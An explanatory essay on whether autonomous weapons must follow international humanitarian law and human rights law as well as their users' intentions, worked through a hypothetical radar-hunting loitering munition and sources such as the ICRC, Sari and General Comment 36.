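# Must Autonomous Weapons Follow the Laws of War as Well as Their Users' Intentions?

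## What it means for a weapon to follow the law and its user's intentions

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies have had such weapons for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the United States Navy in 1980, searches for incoming missiles, evaluates the threat, tracks it and fires with no operator input during the engagement, as the international lawyer Aurel Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). People who deploy such a weapon intend it to do something, and the laws of war limit what they may do. With a rifle, both standards apply to the soldier who aims it. An autonomous weapon takes over part of the aiming, especially the choice of which particular object to hit and when. It can therefore break the law even while doing what its user wanted, or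 because it failed to do so.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

An autonomous weapon is defined by what it does, regardless of its appearance, and it does not need artificial intelligence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, describes how such a weapon works in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when sensor readings match a "target profile", a general description such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person therefore cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

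A remotely piloted drone may carry the same warhead as an autonomous weapon, but A News points out that it may leave the choice of target and the use of force entirely to a human operator. Software that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon either, because it applies no force. Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme, uses computer vision to detect and classify objects in video and satellite images, and its output goes to human analysts. At least one human decision comes between that output and any use of force. Sari adds that the human may only confirm the recommendation, in which case such software and autonomous weapons could differ much more in law than in practice.

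It is harder to separate weapons that choose their targets from weapons that only home in on them. A missile fired at one known radar may steer by that radar's emissions, but somebody has already chosen the target. A missile with a similar seeker, given a search area and a library of enemy signatures, will attack whichever matching radar it finds. A United Nations expert group made roughly this distinction in September 2026. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, the group's chair recorded that a weapon falls outside the class of autonomous weapons if its users have themselves determined the specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, but falls within it if it receives only a category of targets and determines for itself which members to attack. The chair also recorded that a weapon is classified by what it can do, whatever purpose its designers had.

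The group's wording, which refers to weapons and technological components "operating together", is imprecise. Sari warns in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that it may cover a distant sensor merely because its data could be used in a strike. Experts also disagree about whether mines are autonomous weapons. The ICRC treats them as unsophisticated ones, whereas Sari excludes them because a mine only reacts to whatever disturbs it and makes no comparisons.

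Some definitions require much more. British doctrine of 2017 reserved the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Under that definition, a weapon would have to understand what its user wanted to count as autonomous, which would partly settle whether such weapons must follow intentions. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suspect a political motive, since the wording let Britain declare that it had no such weapons. Britain has since softened it. Lundgren and Wood's own base definition covers machine-based weapon systems that "if properly functioning" can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. That condition is useful because an autonomous weapon that malfunctions still counts as one and is still covered by the rules that govern such weapons.

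### The law in outline

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict or the laws of war, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It binds both sides, whoever started the war. It also permits a great deal of killing. For example, a soldier may generally attack enemy soldiers who pose no threat at that moment.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the hostilities. Combatants gain protection once surrender, wounds or capture put them out of the fight (hors de combat). An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances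 at the time. Tanks and military radars usually meet this test by their nature. A hotel may meet it while it houses troops and stop meeting it when they leave.

An attack on a lawful target may kill nearby civilians without breaching the law. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Both sides of the comparison are forecasts, so the outcome alone does not show whether an attack was proportionate. The duties of precaution require attackers to use the information they can get to verify that the target is a military objective, limit the harm to civilians, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Verification comes first because, as Sari observes, nobody can weigh civilian harm against the value of a military target without having established that there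 is a military target.

Human rights law protects individuals against states in peacetime and, on most views, in war. It ordinarily sets a far stricter standard for killing than the laws of war do. A police officer may shoot to kill only when nothing less will protect life, regardless of which side or organisation the target belongs to. How much of that standard applies on a battlefield is disputed.

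### What the user says, wants and is trying to achieve

The user is the commander or operator who decides to deploy the weapon and sets its task. Suppose a commander sends out a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Its task is to spend two hours destroying the enemy's air-defence radars in a fixed area. Similar weapons exist. According to Sari, the Israeli-made Harpy searches a predefined area for radar emissions, compares them with a library of known hostile signatures, and commits to attacking any match without further human confirmation. The commander's munition also has a camera, and its operators can load profiles for vehicles or people.

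The instruction is what the user gives the weapon, here an area, a time limit and a set of signatures. The intention is what the user wants the weapon to do, here to destroy enemy air-defence radars. The intention serves a wider military purpose, such as creating a safe corridor for aircraft that will fly through that evening.

These can diverge even when nobody behaves badly. If the commander's own side captured one of the radars last week and now operates it, a strike on that radar follows the instruction exactly but defeats the intention. If headquarters calls off the flight, a strike on a genuine enemy radar fulfills both the instruction and the intention but no longer serves the corridor's purpose.

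Most of what a commander has in mind never reaches an autonomous weapon. In NATO's targeting procedure, as Sari describes it, staff pass candidate targets through political, operational, intelligence and legal filters, check the supporting evidence, and rank the approved targets according to the commander's intent and objectives. The weapon enters near the end of this process with a target profile to match. The commander can express everything else only through the choice of profile, area and hours of operation.

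The commander's wider purpose also has some bearing on whether an attack is lawful, because proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage. The ICRC notes that the advantage from destroying identical objects changes with the military situation. If the flight is cancelled, destroying the radar may bring less advantage, and the law then permits less harm to the civilians around it. A weapon that carries a signature library but no information about the purpose therefore lacks one of the two quantities needed to judge proportionality.

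### Three readings of "must conform"

Hardly anyone would deny the weak form of the claim that an autonomous weapon must conform to the law. This capability reading requires only that people be able to use the weapon lawfully. The ICRC holds that parties to a conflict must determine whether their weapons are "capable of being used" in accordance with IHL, and that for autonomous weapons this means in all the normal or expected circumstances of their use. In the ICRC's view, a weapon fails this test if its user cannot understand, predict or explain its output, because the user would be firing it without knowing what it will do. But a weapon can pass the test, as rifles do, and still be used to commit crimes.

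The conduct reading is stricter, requiring every strike the weapon carries out to be lawful. The ICRC also wants users to make sure, before activation, that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any point in its active period, would be lawful. A weapon can meet this requirement without registering any legal considerations. For example, if a ship's crew switches on an automatic gun over an empty stretch of sea where only an enemy missile could set it off, each shot will be lawful because the crew chose the place and time well.

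On the responsiveness reading, the weapon's own behaviour must change when the legally relevant facts change, and it must hold back when the law requires it, even if its user wants it to go ahead. Philosophers discuss a related condition, tracking, as part of what they call meaningful human control. This reading is in tension with the ICRC's position that only humans may determine whether an attack is lawful and that they cannot delegate this to a machine process, but the two do not strictly contradict each other. For example, a munition might break off its attack whenever its camera detected a red cross on a roof, and its designers could call that a technical safeguard that leaves every legal determination to people.

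A weapon can satisfy either the conduct reading or the responsiveness reading without satisfying the other. A weapon built to respond to legally relevant facts can misperceive them and kill the wrong people, while the gun over the empty sea behaves lawfully without responding to any legal consideration. Someone may therefore hold that autonomous weapons must behave lawfully but need not respond to law, or may want responsiveness as a safeguard while admitting that it will sometimes fail.

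### The radar munition in four cases

The munition's two hours over the area could go wrong, or go disturbingly right, in several ways.

- Case A: the munition mistakes a civilian object for a radar and destroys it.
- Case B: it finds a real enemy radar, but a civilian bus has stopped beside the radar since launch.
- Case C: the commander orders it to attack every vehicle in the area, civilian ones included.
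- Case D: the operators have added enemy soldiers to its target profile, and it finds some of them bathing in a river. They are lawful targets, but a human soldier might spare them.

In Case A, the strike goes against both the commander's intention and the law, because the commander wanted a radar destroyed and the law allows attacks only on military objectives. A better sensor or a narrower signature library would help with both. The munition may still have followed its instruction exactly, for example if the object was a civilian weather radar and the signature was broad enough to fit it. Whether anybody broke the law is a separate question, because a mistake made after careful checks differs from one the user should have foreseen.

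Case B is harder to classify. The strike complies with the principle of distinction, because the radar is a military objective and the munition hits what the commander meant it to hit. But the expected deaths on the bus may be excessive, depending on how many people are aboard and the radar's military value at the time, and a human attacker who saw the bus might have to wait for it to drive on. The instruction doesn't cover a strike with the bus there, so whether the munition followed the commander's intention depends on what the commander would have wanted, which an observer on the ground couldn't tell from the strike. If the commander would have called the strike off, the munition followed the instruction but not the intention, and the intention was consistent with the law. If the commander would have gone ahead anyway and the harm is excessive, the intention conflicts with the law.

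The ICRC and Sari also disagree about when the legal duties apply in such a case. The ICRC holds that the user must make the assessment before activating the weapon and account for all reasonably foreseeable changes between then and the strike. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the particular object under attack and lasts until someone or something has identified that object, so a user cannot fully meet it at launch. Since proportionality depends on verification, which view is right affects what the law requires when the bus pulls up.

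Case C is the only clear-cut conflict between the law and the user's intentions. The commander's instruction and intention agree, but the principle of distinction forbids the attack. The more reliably the munition does what the commander wants, the more civilians it kills. Under the capability reading, the munition itself is not at fault, because people could have used it lawfully. Under the conduct reading, the strikes on civilians are violations. Only the responsiveness reading implies that the munition should have held back despite the order, and whether it is sensible to require that of a weapon is a separate and much more contested question.

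In case D, the user's intention and the law again do not conflict. The commander wants enemy soldiers attacked, and IHL permits it because the bathing soldiers have not surrendered or been incapacitated by wounds or unconsciousness. But IHL does not require a soldier to shoot, and one who spares them breaks none of its rules, though he may disobey an order. The reason to spare them is mercy, or some moral reason that IHL does not enforce, so a munition that responded only to IHL would have no basis for sparing them. The ICRC would object to using an autonomous weapon here at all. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly, because a generalised profile is unlikely to capture the many signs that a person has surrendered or is wounded. If human rights law also applies, one would have to ask whether it was necessary to kill these men at all.

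## What humanitarian law requires, and of whom

The ICRC's demand that every possible strike be lawful, like its objection to using the munition against bathing soldiers, rests on rules that mostly predate today's autonomous weapons. The main text is *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and governs international armed conflicts but does not mention autonomous weapons. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which states discuss such weapons, agreed that humanitarian law applies fully to them. The agreement did not settle what the law requires of someone who launches a weapon that will pick its own target, or when those requirements apply.

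### The law of weapons and the law of attacks

A weapon can be unlawful in itself, regardless of who uses it or what the target is. Article 35 of the Protocol prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". This rule protects soldiers as well as civilians, and it concerns the injuries a weapon causes. It has little to do with autonomy, since a munition that finds its own target causes no worse injuries than a piloted one with the same warhead. Likewise, an autonomous vehicle that sprayed nerve gas would be illegal because of the gas.

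The ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature is much more directly relevant to autonomy. It covers any weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. For an autonomous weapon, the ICRC breaks this down into four successive requirements: the target profile must describe actual military objectives, the sensor must accurately measure the features in the profile, the software must trigger a strike only on a match, and the strike must hit the object selected. The commander's radar munition probably passes, because military radars are distinctive and there are places where nothing else resembles them. Article 36 requires states parties to examine such questions before they adopt a new weapon.

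Most targeting law governs attacks rather than weapons, and an attacker can break it with a legal weapon. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so shooting down a missile with a ship's gun is an attack, just as bombing is. The law sets rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, which are liable to strike military objectives and civilians alike because the attacker has not aimed at a specific objective or cannot do so with the means chosen.

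| Rule | Article of the Protocol | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|
| No weapons that cause unnecessary suffering | 35(2) | 70 |
| No weapons that are indiscriminate by nature | 51(4)(b)–(c) | 71 |
| Distinction | 48, 51(2), 52 | 1, 7 |
| No indiscriminate attacks | 51(4) | 11–13 |
| Proportionality | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14 |
| Precautions in attack | 57 | 15–21 |
| Duty to cancel or suspend an attack | 57(2)(b) | 19 |
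| Protection of persons hors de combat | 41 | 47 |

The right-hand column matters because some important military powers never joined the treaty. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed without ratifying, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Neither the United States, which developed the Phalanx, nor Israel, which developed the Harpy, is therefore a party. Customary law, which grows out of practice that states generally accept as law, still binds them. The numbers come from an ICRC study of customary law. The study is not itself law, and the United States has criticised its method, but the dispute hardly concerns the core rules. Miller, a US Army lawyer writing in his own name, notes in *Command Responsibility* (2021) that the United States supports many of the treaty's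 provisions because they match its long-standing practice or rest on customary principles.

Customary law may be less strict than the treaty when it is unclear whether a person or object is civilian. The treaty requires attackers to presume that they are, while the ICRC describes the general duty as assessing whether there are enough indications to warrant an attack.

Article 41 of the Protocol protects anyone whom the attacker recognises as hors de combat (out of the fight) and also anyone who, in the circumstances, "should be recognized" as such. On a natural reading, the user of an autonomous weapon cannot excuse an attack on someone surrendering by saying that the weapon's sensors could not detect the surrender. Surrender is hard to detect, and states do not even agree on what a white flag means. The ICRC lists Belgium and France among those that take it as surrender, and Canada and the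 United States among those that take it as a wish to negotiate. Article 42 forbids attacks on someone parachuting from an aircraft in distress but gives airborne troops no such protection, so two parachutists who look the same can differ in legal status.

Article 40 also forbids fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors. The ICRC argues that a force could break this rule, even without ordering that no one survive, by sending out large numbers of anti-personnel weapons that cannot recognise surrender or wounds. In the ICRC's view, the force should expect these weapons to keep striking people who are already defenceless.

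### Case A: a civilian object that looks like a radar

Before launch, the commander needs reason to believe that whatever triggers the munition will be a military objective at the time of the strike. The ICRC considers this prediction least risky for things that are military objectives by nature, because their status changes little between launch and strike. A merchant ship is unlikely to match an enemy submarine's signature, but a target profile for utility trucks taken over by soldiers will also fit trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

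Case A therefore depends on the signature library and on what else was emitting in the area. If the staff looked for civilian emitters, found none, and chose a signature narrow enough to exclude known types of weather radar, but the munition then misread a reflection, the commander has probably broken no rule. The commander aimed the attack at military objectives and did what was feasible to verify them, and the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

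If a weather station was marked on a public map and its radar fell within the target signature, the commander launched a weapon that a civilian object was reasonably likely to trigger. The ICRC classes such a launch as an indiscriminate attack, and it takes the same view when users do not know what else could trigger their weapon. Commanders therefore need to know how the sensors work, how they perform at night or in bad weather, and how they react to deception. Such deception may be lawful, because Article 37 of the Protocol lists decoys among the permitted ruses of war, so commanders also need to consider how the munition would respond to a false emitter.

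These duties extend beyond the commander. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes the staff who drew the area and loaded the library. How responsibility divides among them is unsettled. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that some states and experts insist on a single responsible commander, while others accept sharing responsibility along the chain of command. Critics of sharing fear that it will leave nobody accountable. Its defenders answer that modern targeting already works this way, and that sharing does no harm as long as everyone knows who decides what and someone can trace the decisions afterwards.

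### Case B: a bus beside the radar

Case B is difficult because the bus arrived after the last human judgement about whether the expected harm would be excessive. Which judgement is legally relevant depends on when the attack began, and Boulanin and colleagues point out that the treaty's definition of an attack does not specify this.

The ICRC counts each engagement as a separate attack that begins when the weapon is activated. It finds support in the law of landmines, where a 1996 protocol to the CCW applies several of the usual rules on attacks to the laying of a mine, although the mine may not go off for months. Dating the attack from activation means that someone is still there to assess it. Oddly, it also means that if the munition finds no radar, there was no attack, and if it finds two, there were two attacks, both of which began before anyone knew that either would happen.

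In a 2019 working paper quoted by Boulanin and colleagues, the United States suggested that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack. An attack might instead begin when the weapon directly endangers someone. That could be when the munition picks the radar, or earlier, when it starts comparing signals with its library. Even on the landmine analogy, a munition that flies some distance with its search function off might not begin an attack until it arrives.

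The legal assessment of the bus strike depends on when the attack begins. If it begins at activation, proportionality depends on what the commander could foresee then. When a bus passes the radar every hour, the commander can foresee it and must count its passengers in the expected harm, pick other hours or use another weapon. If the radar is on a closed military site and the driver strayed there while fleeing fighting elsewhere, the launch was probably lawful even if the strike kills everyone aboard. If the attack begins only when the munition selects the radar, nobody has assessed the harm at the relevant time. The commander is then at fault for arranging such an attack, unless the forecast made at launch can substitute for a fresh assessment.

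No treaty article specifies how long a judgement made before a strike remains valid. Boulanin and colleagues report a dominant view among states that this depends on the surroundings. Where the scene is static or controlled and there are no civilians, an early judgement may last. The more the scene changes, the closer to the strike the judgement has to be made. For example, a judgement made two hours before a strike may still hold over open sea but be long out of date beside a bus route.

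The commander must also forecast the military advantage. The ICRC accepts that a user who sends loitering weapons against radars as part of a larger attack on the enemy's air defences may assess the value of each strike in the context of the whole attack. The commander can therefore count what the loss of this radar contributes to the collapse of the air-defence network. But the larger attack must be a finite event with defined limits, and the commander must justify each strike outside it separately. A commander may not add up the value of everything the munition might find in two hours and weigh the total against the harm to one bus.

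Article 57(2)(b) also requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm may be excessive. The article does not specify to whom this must become apparent. If it must be apparent to a person, the duty never arises when no one is watching the munition's camera. That reading would give commanders an incentive to cut the video link.

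Some states and experts avoid this result by inferring that someone must supervise the weapon and be able to stop it. Others object that the inference would also outlaw fire-and-forget missiles, which militaries use routinely and nobody can recall after launch. They also doubt that a human supervisor adds much to a fight at machine speed. This is a good objection to a blanket supervision rule, but it helps the commander less, because a bus has far more time to appear while a munition loiters for two hours than while a missile flies to a chosen target.

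The ICRC wants weapons that let users monitor the situation and intervene in time, but it does not insist on supervision in every case. It wants any weapon without that capacity to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its purpose. Self-destruction after two hours would not protect passengers who arrive after one hour. The ICRC's more useful argument here is that users cannot plead that their weapon made a precaution impossible if another weapon would feasibly have allowed it. Feasible means practicable in all the circumstances, including the military ones. If the commander had a munition with a working video link, launching the unwatched one may itself be a breach. If enemy jamming defeats every link, the law may permit the unwatched launch, but the commander must then compensate beforehand by choosing a smaller area, a shorter window or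 a radar far from any road. Leaving the weapon unwatched for two hours over a radar beside a public road would be very hard to justify.

Finally, suppose the munition's software could recognise a bus and break off the attack. In the ICRC's view, no such feature fulfils the duty of precaution on its own. Yet if it works reliably and barely hinders the mission, a commander who leaves it switched off has failed to take a feasible precaution. The duty is still the commander's, but the munition's design matters because the duty covers the commander's choice of equipment and settings.

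### Case C: an order to attack every vehicle

Judging Case C requires no forecast, because the commander knows at launch that the profile covers civilian vehicles and wants the munition to hit them. That breaks the rule of distinction, and no military advantage can justify it, because proportionality concerns only incidental harm from an attack on a lawful target. The delay before a strike matters only because a longer one leaves more time to recall the munition. Staff who load the profile knowing its purpose take part in the violation.

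The munition remains a lawful weapon throughout. All the rules this order breaks apply to the people who gave it or carried it out, and no treaty provision requires the munition itself not to attack.

### Whom the law binds

The United States reads the law this way. According to the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons, and the law does not require weapons to make legal determinations, even when their software makes factual determinations such as whether to engage an object. Miller reports that in 2019 the American delegation told the United Nations expert group that the key issue was ensuring that machines "help effectuate the intention of commanders and the operators of weapon systems".

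The premise is hard to fault, because having an obligation requires being able to understand it and to answer for breaking it. The CCW's parties accepted this in 2019 when they adopted 11 guiding principles, including that people must remain responsible for decisions on using weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines.

A weapon that has no duties may still need to behave in a certain way, because somebody else's duty can require it. The law that obliges lorry drivers to stop at red lights does not bind the lorry, but it does make it unlawful to drive one without brakes. Carrying out the commander's intention does not ensure compliance either, since the munition in Case C does so perfectly and the attack is still unlawful. American lawyers can correctly answer that the law deals with such a commander directly, but then the focus on intentions protects civilians only if commanders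 intend lawful things, or if somebody stops the ones who do not.

The ICRC uses the same premise to reject weapons that users cannot understand, predict or explain. It reasons that if people must judge every strike in advance, they have to know what the weapon will do. The ICRC set out this analysis in October 2025 and reissued it in March 2026 with an executive summary and editorial updates.

Human judgement does require predictability, because nobody can assess a strike that they have no means of foreseeing. The ICRC's claim that people can make this assessment only before activation is weaker, since it also reports that operators supervise almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. A supervisor can keep assessing, so the need to foresee everything at launch applies in full only to weapons that nobody watches. The ICRC also asks users to ensure that all possible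 strikes comply with the law, but then limits what they must consider to reasonably foreseeable changes. This limited duty resembles what the law requires of other attackers. Without the limit, users would have to guarantee compliance, which artillery officers cannot do either.

The legal test for an indiscriminate weapon is whether users can direct it and limit its effects. A seeker that had correctly distinguished warships from merchant ships in many thousands of realistic trials would arguably pass, even if nobody could explain its inner workings. An explanation would still be useful because it would help show whether the trials resembled the war, and investigators would want one if something went wrong.

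The ICRC has a stronger case against weapons that keep learning after launch and against complex swarms, whose behaviour may emerge from the interaction of many units. Users may have only a probability distribution to predict what these weapons will do, and the ICRC thinks such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature. Artillery officers also rely on probability distributions, but theirs describe how far shells fall from a point that a person chose. A swarm's distribution might also cover the kind of object it hits, and the rule of distinction leaves little room for chance in that.

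In *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare* (2016), Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti compare an army attacking people to a public authority making decisions about them. Administrative law commonly forbids an authority to bind itself in advance by a rigid rule, because it owes the person affected actual consideration of their case. They argue that an autonomous weapon binds the state in the same way, since its programmers and users settle how it will act before anyone knows whom it will meet. On this view, a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers could still be unlawful.

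Parts of the treaty fit this argument. Article 57 requires constant care, and whether an object is a military objective depends on the circumstances ruling at the time. But people may plan an attack hours ahead, and most of the duties of precaution require only what is feasible. State practice is a larger obstacle. Anti-vehicle mines strike whatever sets them off, and states have restricted them without banning them. Ships' guns fire at missiles without anyone considering the particular missile. The analogy with administrative law is persuasive when a weapon attacks individual people but hardly applies when it attacks a missile, so it cannot show that the law forbids autonomous weapons in general. Even for attacks on people, the analogy relies on a duty that extends the treaty's wording.

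A duty of discretion would also require more than having a person press the final button. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that software agents built on language models can leave human judgement without substance before that point, by selecting which battlefield data to gather and interpreting them. If she is right, an army could have a person decide on every strike and still fail the test Lieblich and Benvenisti propose.

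Boulanin and colleagues trace such disputes to a disagreement about what humanitarian law is for. If its purpose is to prevent unlawful effects, militaries may use any mix of people and machines that avoids them, and whether software can assess proportionality is a technical question. If the law also requires people to do the reasoning, better software will never satisfy that requirement. Some states and experts take a middle view, that people alone bear the duties but may, or perhaps should, rely on machines where that makes unlawful harm less likely. This view fits the treaty best because it explains both why the rules address people and why precautions depend on the means available.

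Humanitarian law is also fairly definite about the weapon. People must be able to use it lawfully, and its strikes must be lawful as far as its users can foresee and control them. The weapon itself has to respond to legally relevant facts only where building in or switching on that response is a feasible way for its users to meet their duties.

### Who answers for an unlawful strike

State responsibility is the broadest form of responsibility. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces and, if the case demands, liable to pay compensation. Launching a munition is such an act, so the state is responsible for the strike even if the munition selected the target. A claimant must prove a breach, but generally need not prove that anyone meant harm unless the rule in question refers to intention. If the staff in Case A took every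 feasible precaution and the munition still destroyed a civilian object, there may have been no breach, and the owner may then have no claim under the laws of war.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, as Miller summarises it, commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent, report and punish them. Commanders must also seek out information that is reasonably available. Miller proposes the doctrine as a model for human control over autonomous weapons. Under this model, commanders should understand what the weapon can and cannot do, limit at least the time and space in which it operates, and be able to investigate when it does something unexpected.

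Command responsibility applies well to autonomous weapons as a standard of good command, but poorly as a basis for conviction, because it presupposes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a munition cannot commit one. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, applies only to natural persons. In Case C, the commander is directly liable for giving the order, and a superior who learned of it and did nothing could also be liable under command responsibility. In Case A, there may be no underlying crime, and any criminal liability would have to rest on what the commander personally did and knew.

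War crimes generally require a guilty state of mind. The treaty's grave breaches require wilful conduct, and the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read "wilfully" to include recklessness. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and for disproportionate attacks the attacker must have known that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. The commander in Case C meets all of these standards. If the strike in Case A killed the staff of a weather station that nobody had looked for, the commander might count as reckless. That could be enough under the Yugoslavia tribunal's reading but probably not under the Rome Statute. A commander who never learned of the bus in Case B lacks the knowledge the Statute requires, even if any careful officer would have expected a bus.

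Careless use of an autonomous weapon can be unlawful without being a war crime, although national military codes may punish it as negligence or dereliction of duty. Philosophers call a broader version of this worry the responsibility gap. The legal gap may be narrower, because the state is still responsible for breaches that nobody committed on purpose.

### The Martens clause

Opponents of autonomous weapons also rely on the Martens clause, which sets no specific rule of its own. It is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. Its modern version, in Article 1(2) of the Protocol, provides that in cases no treaty covers, civilians and combatants remain protected by established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

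Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation whose argument Boulanin and colleagues summarise, holds that autonomous weapons without sufficient human control violate both standards. It argues that humanity requires compassion and ethical guidance, which machines lack, and that many governments, experts and members of the public have expressed moral discomfort at letting machines decide to use force against people. In a bolder version of the argument, the clause's principles are peremptory norms, which override other rules and which states cannot set aside by agreement.

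The clause can support some of this. It blocks the inference that whatever no treaty forbids is allowed, which would otherwise favour every new weapon. It also gives lawyers a reason to prefer the more humane reading of an ambiguous rule. For example, the duty to cancel an attack when a problem "becomes apparent" is ambiguous, and the clause is a reason not to read it as letting a commander avoid the duty by not looking for problems.

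It is doubtful that the Martens Clause can outlaw a class of weapons on its own. The clause applies where treaties do not, and states agree that existing law covers autonomous weapons, although the clause's advocates can reply that no treaty deals with handing over the decision to kill. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice affirmed the clause but still found no comprehensive ban on them. The clause's two standards, humanity and public conscience, are also open to dispute. Russia has argued, without expressly invoking the clause, that autonomous weapons remove errors that stem from an operator's mental state or moral attitudes and so make unintended attacks on civilians less likely. If that is right, the principle of humanity might be a reason to use them. Boulanin and colleagues ask which public and whose conscience should count, since states, experts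 and opinion surveys do not all agree.

The ICRC leaves the Martens Clause out of its legal analysis. It does warn that, without clear limits, future practice could undermine the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, and gives this as a reason for states to agree on new rules. The clause is a better argument for new rules than for the claim that a ban already exists.

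## What human rights law adds

Human rights law has a more specific rule about killing than the Martens clause, which invokes humanity in general terms. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties, provides that "No one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life." Several states, including the United States and Israel, have joined this treaty but not Additional Protocol I. The standard for an "arbitrary" killing differs between a battlefield and a city street, as does the law on autonomous weapons.

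### The right to life and General Comment 36

The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts that monitors the Covenant, interprets Article 6 in detail in its *General comment No. 36* (2019). The Committee calls the right to life "the supreme right from which no derogation is permitted", even in armed conflict. Derogation means suspending a right during an emergency, so a government at war may restrict public meetings but may not suspend Article 6.

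Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) note in *Programmed to Obey* that the Human Rights Committee reads the right to life broadly. The right includes an entitlement to a life with dignity, and it covers acts that may be expected to cause an early death as well as acts intended to cause one. A state can therefore violate the right without intending to kill anyone.

The Committee uses autonomous weapons as an example when discussing states' duties in developing, buying, selling or deploying weapons. It thought developing autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raised difficult legal and ethical questions, including who would be responsible for their use. It concluded that states should not develop such weapons and put them into operation, in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with Article 6 and other international law.

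This position is conditional and puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon. The reference to compassion does not seem to disqualify every autonomous weapon, even though none of them feels any, because the Committee would then have had no reason to add an "unless". Shany and Shereshevsky read the passage as recommending a human rights assessment, comparable to a weapons review, whose result the Committee left open. General comments do not bind states, although courts and governments give them some weight.

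### Force as a last resort

Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* sets out three requirements for a lawful killing outside armed conflict: it must be necessary to protect human life, it must be a last resort, and the force must be proportionate to the threat. A police officer may therefore shoot someone who is about to stab a hostage if nothing less will stop the attack, but may not shoot a known gang member who is asleep, regardless of his past actions.

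Under IHL, unlike human rights law, a sleeping enemy soldier is a lawful target because of his status. Proportionality also differs, because IHL counts only harm to civilians, whereas in policing the life that counts is that of the person the officer shoots.

Suppose a government takes the software from the commander's radar munition, with the profile for people loaded, and installs it in an armed drone that patrols a border in peacetime. The drone detects a man crossing a closed strip of land at night, classifies him correctly and kills him. On a battlefield, identifying an enemy soldier who was still in the fight just as accurately could have made the strike lawful. At the border the killing is arbitrary, because crossing the strip threatens nobody's life. The profile describes what the man looks like and where he is, but the law depends on what he is about to do, so a better camera would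 not make the killing lawful, even if it showed a rifle on his back.

Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary*, a briefing on autonomous weapons outside the usual setting of war, discusses sentry weapons of this kind and derives from human rights law a duty to "individuate" the use of force. Under this duty, a state has to justify using force against the particular person targeted, and it is not enough that the person belongs to a category such as "people in the closed strip".

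Human rights law also changes when the judgement must be made. The ICRC's account of IHL allows a commander to assess a strike before launch if the situation is stable enough. Under the policing standard, however, nobody can decide hours in advance that killing an unknown person will be the last resort. The facts that justify police force may arise within seconds and disappear as quickly, for example when a man drops his knife. Whoever or whatever applies the force must respond to that change. The policing standard therefore comes much closer than IHL to requiring a response to the facts at the moment of the strike, though this does not mean that a machine may make that response.

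Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, argued in a November 2026 statement reported in Blick's *Volker Türk* that machines cannot continuously assess, in context, whether force is necessary and whether less harmful means are available. He concluded that any force they used in policing would be unlawful. He applied this to less-lethal weapons too, so replacing a drone's warhead with an electric shock device would not satisfy him.

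"Without exception" is a strong conclusion to draw from a claim about what machines can do. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that nobody could program a robot for every possible situation, but police academies can't prepare officers for every situation either, and the law requires officers to judge reasonably in the one they face. A better argument is that officers have alternatives to shooting, such as warning, waiting, retreating, negotiating or making an arrest. A state that sends a drone able only to fire has removed most of these options before the encounter begins, so it can hardly call the shot a last resort. To rule out a machine that could do all of these things and judge well among them, Türk would need a further reason, such as dignity.

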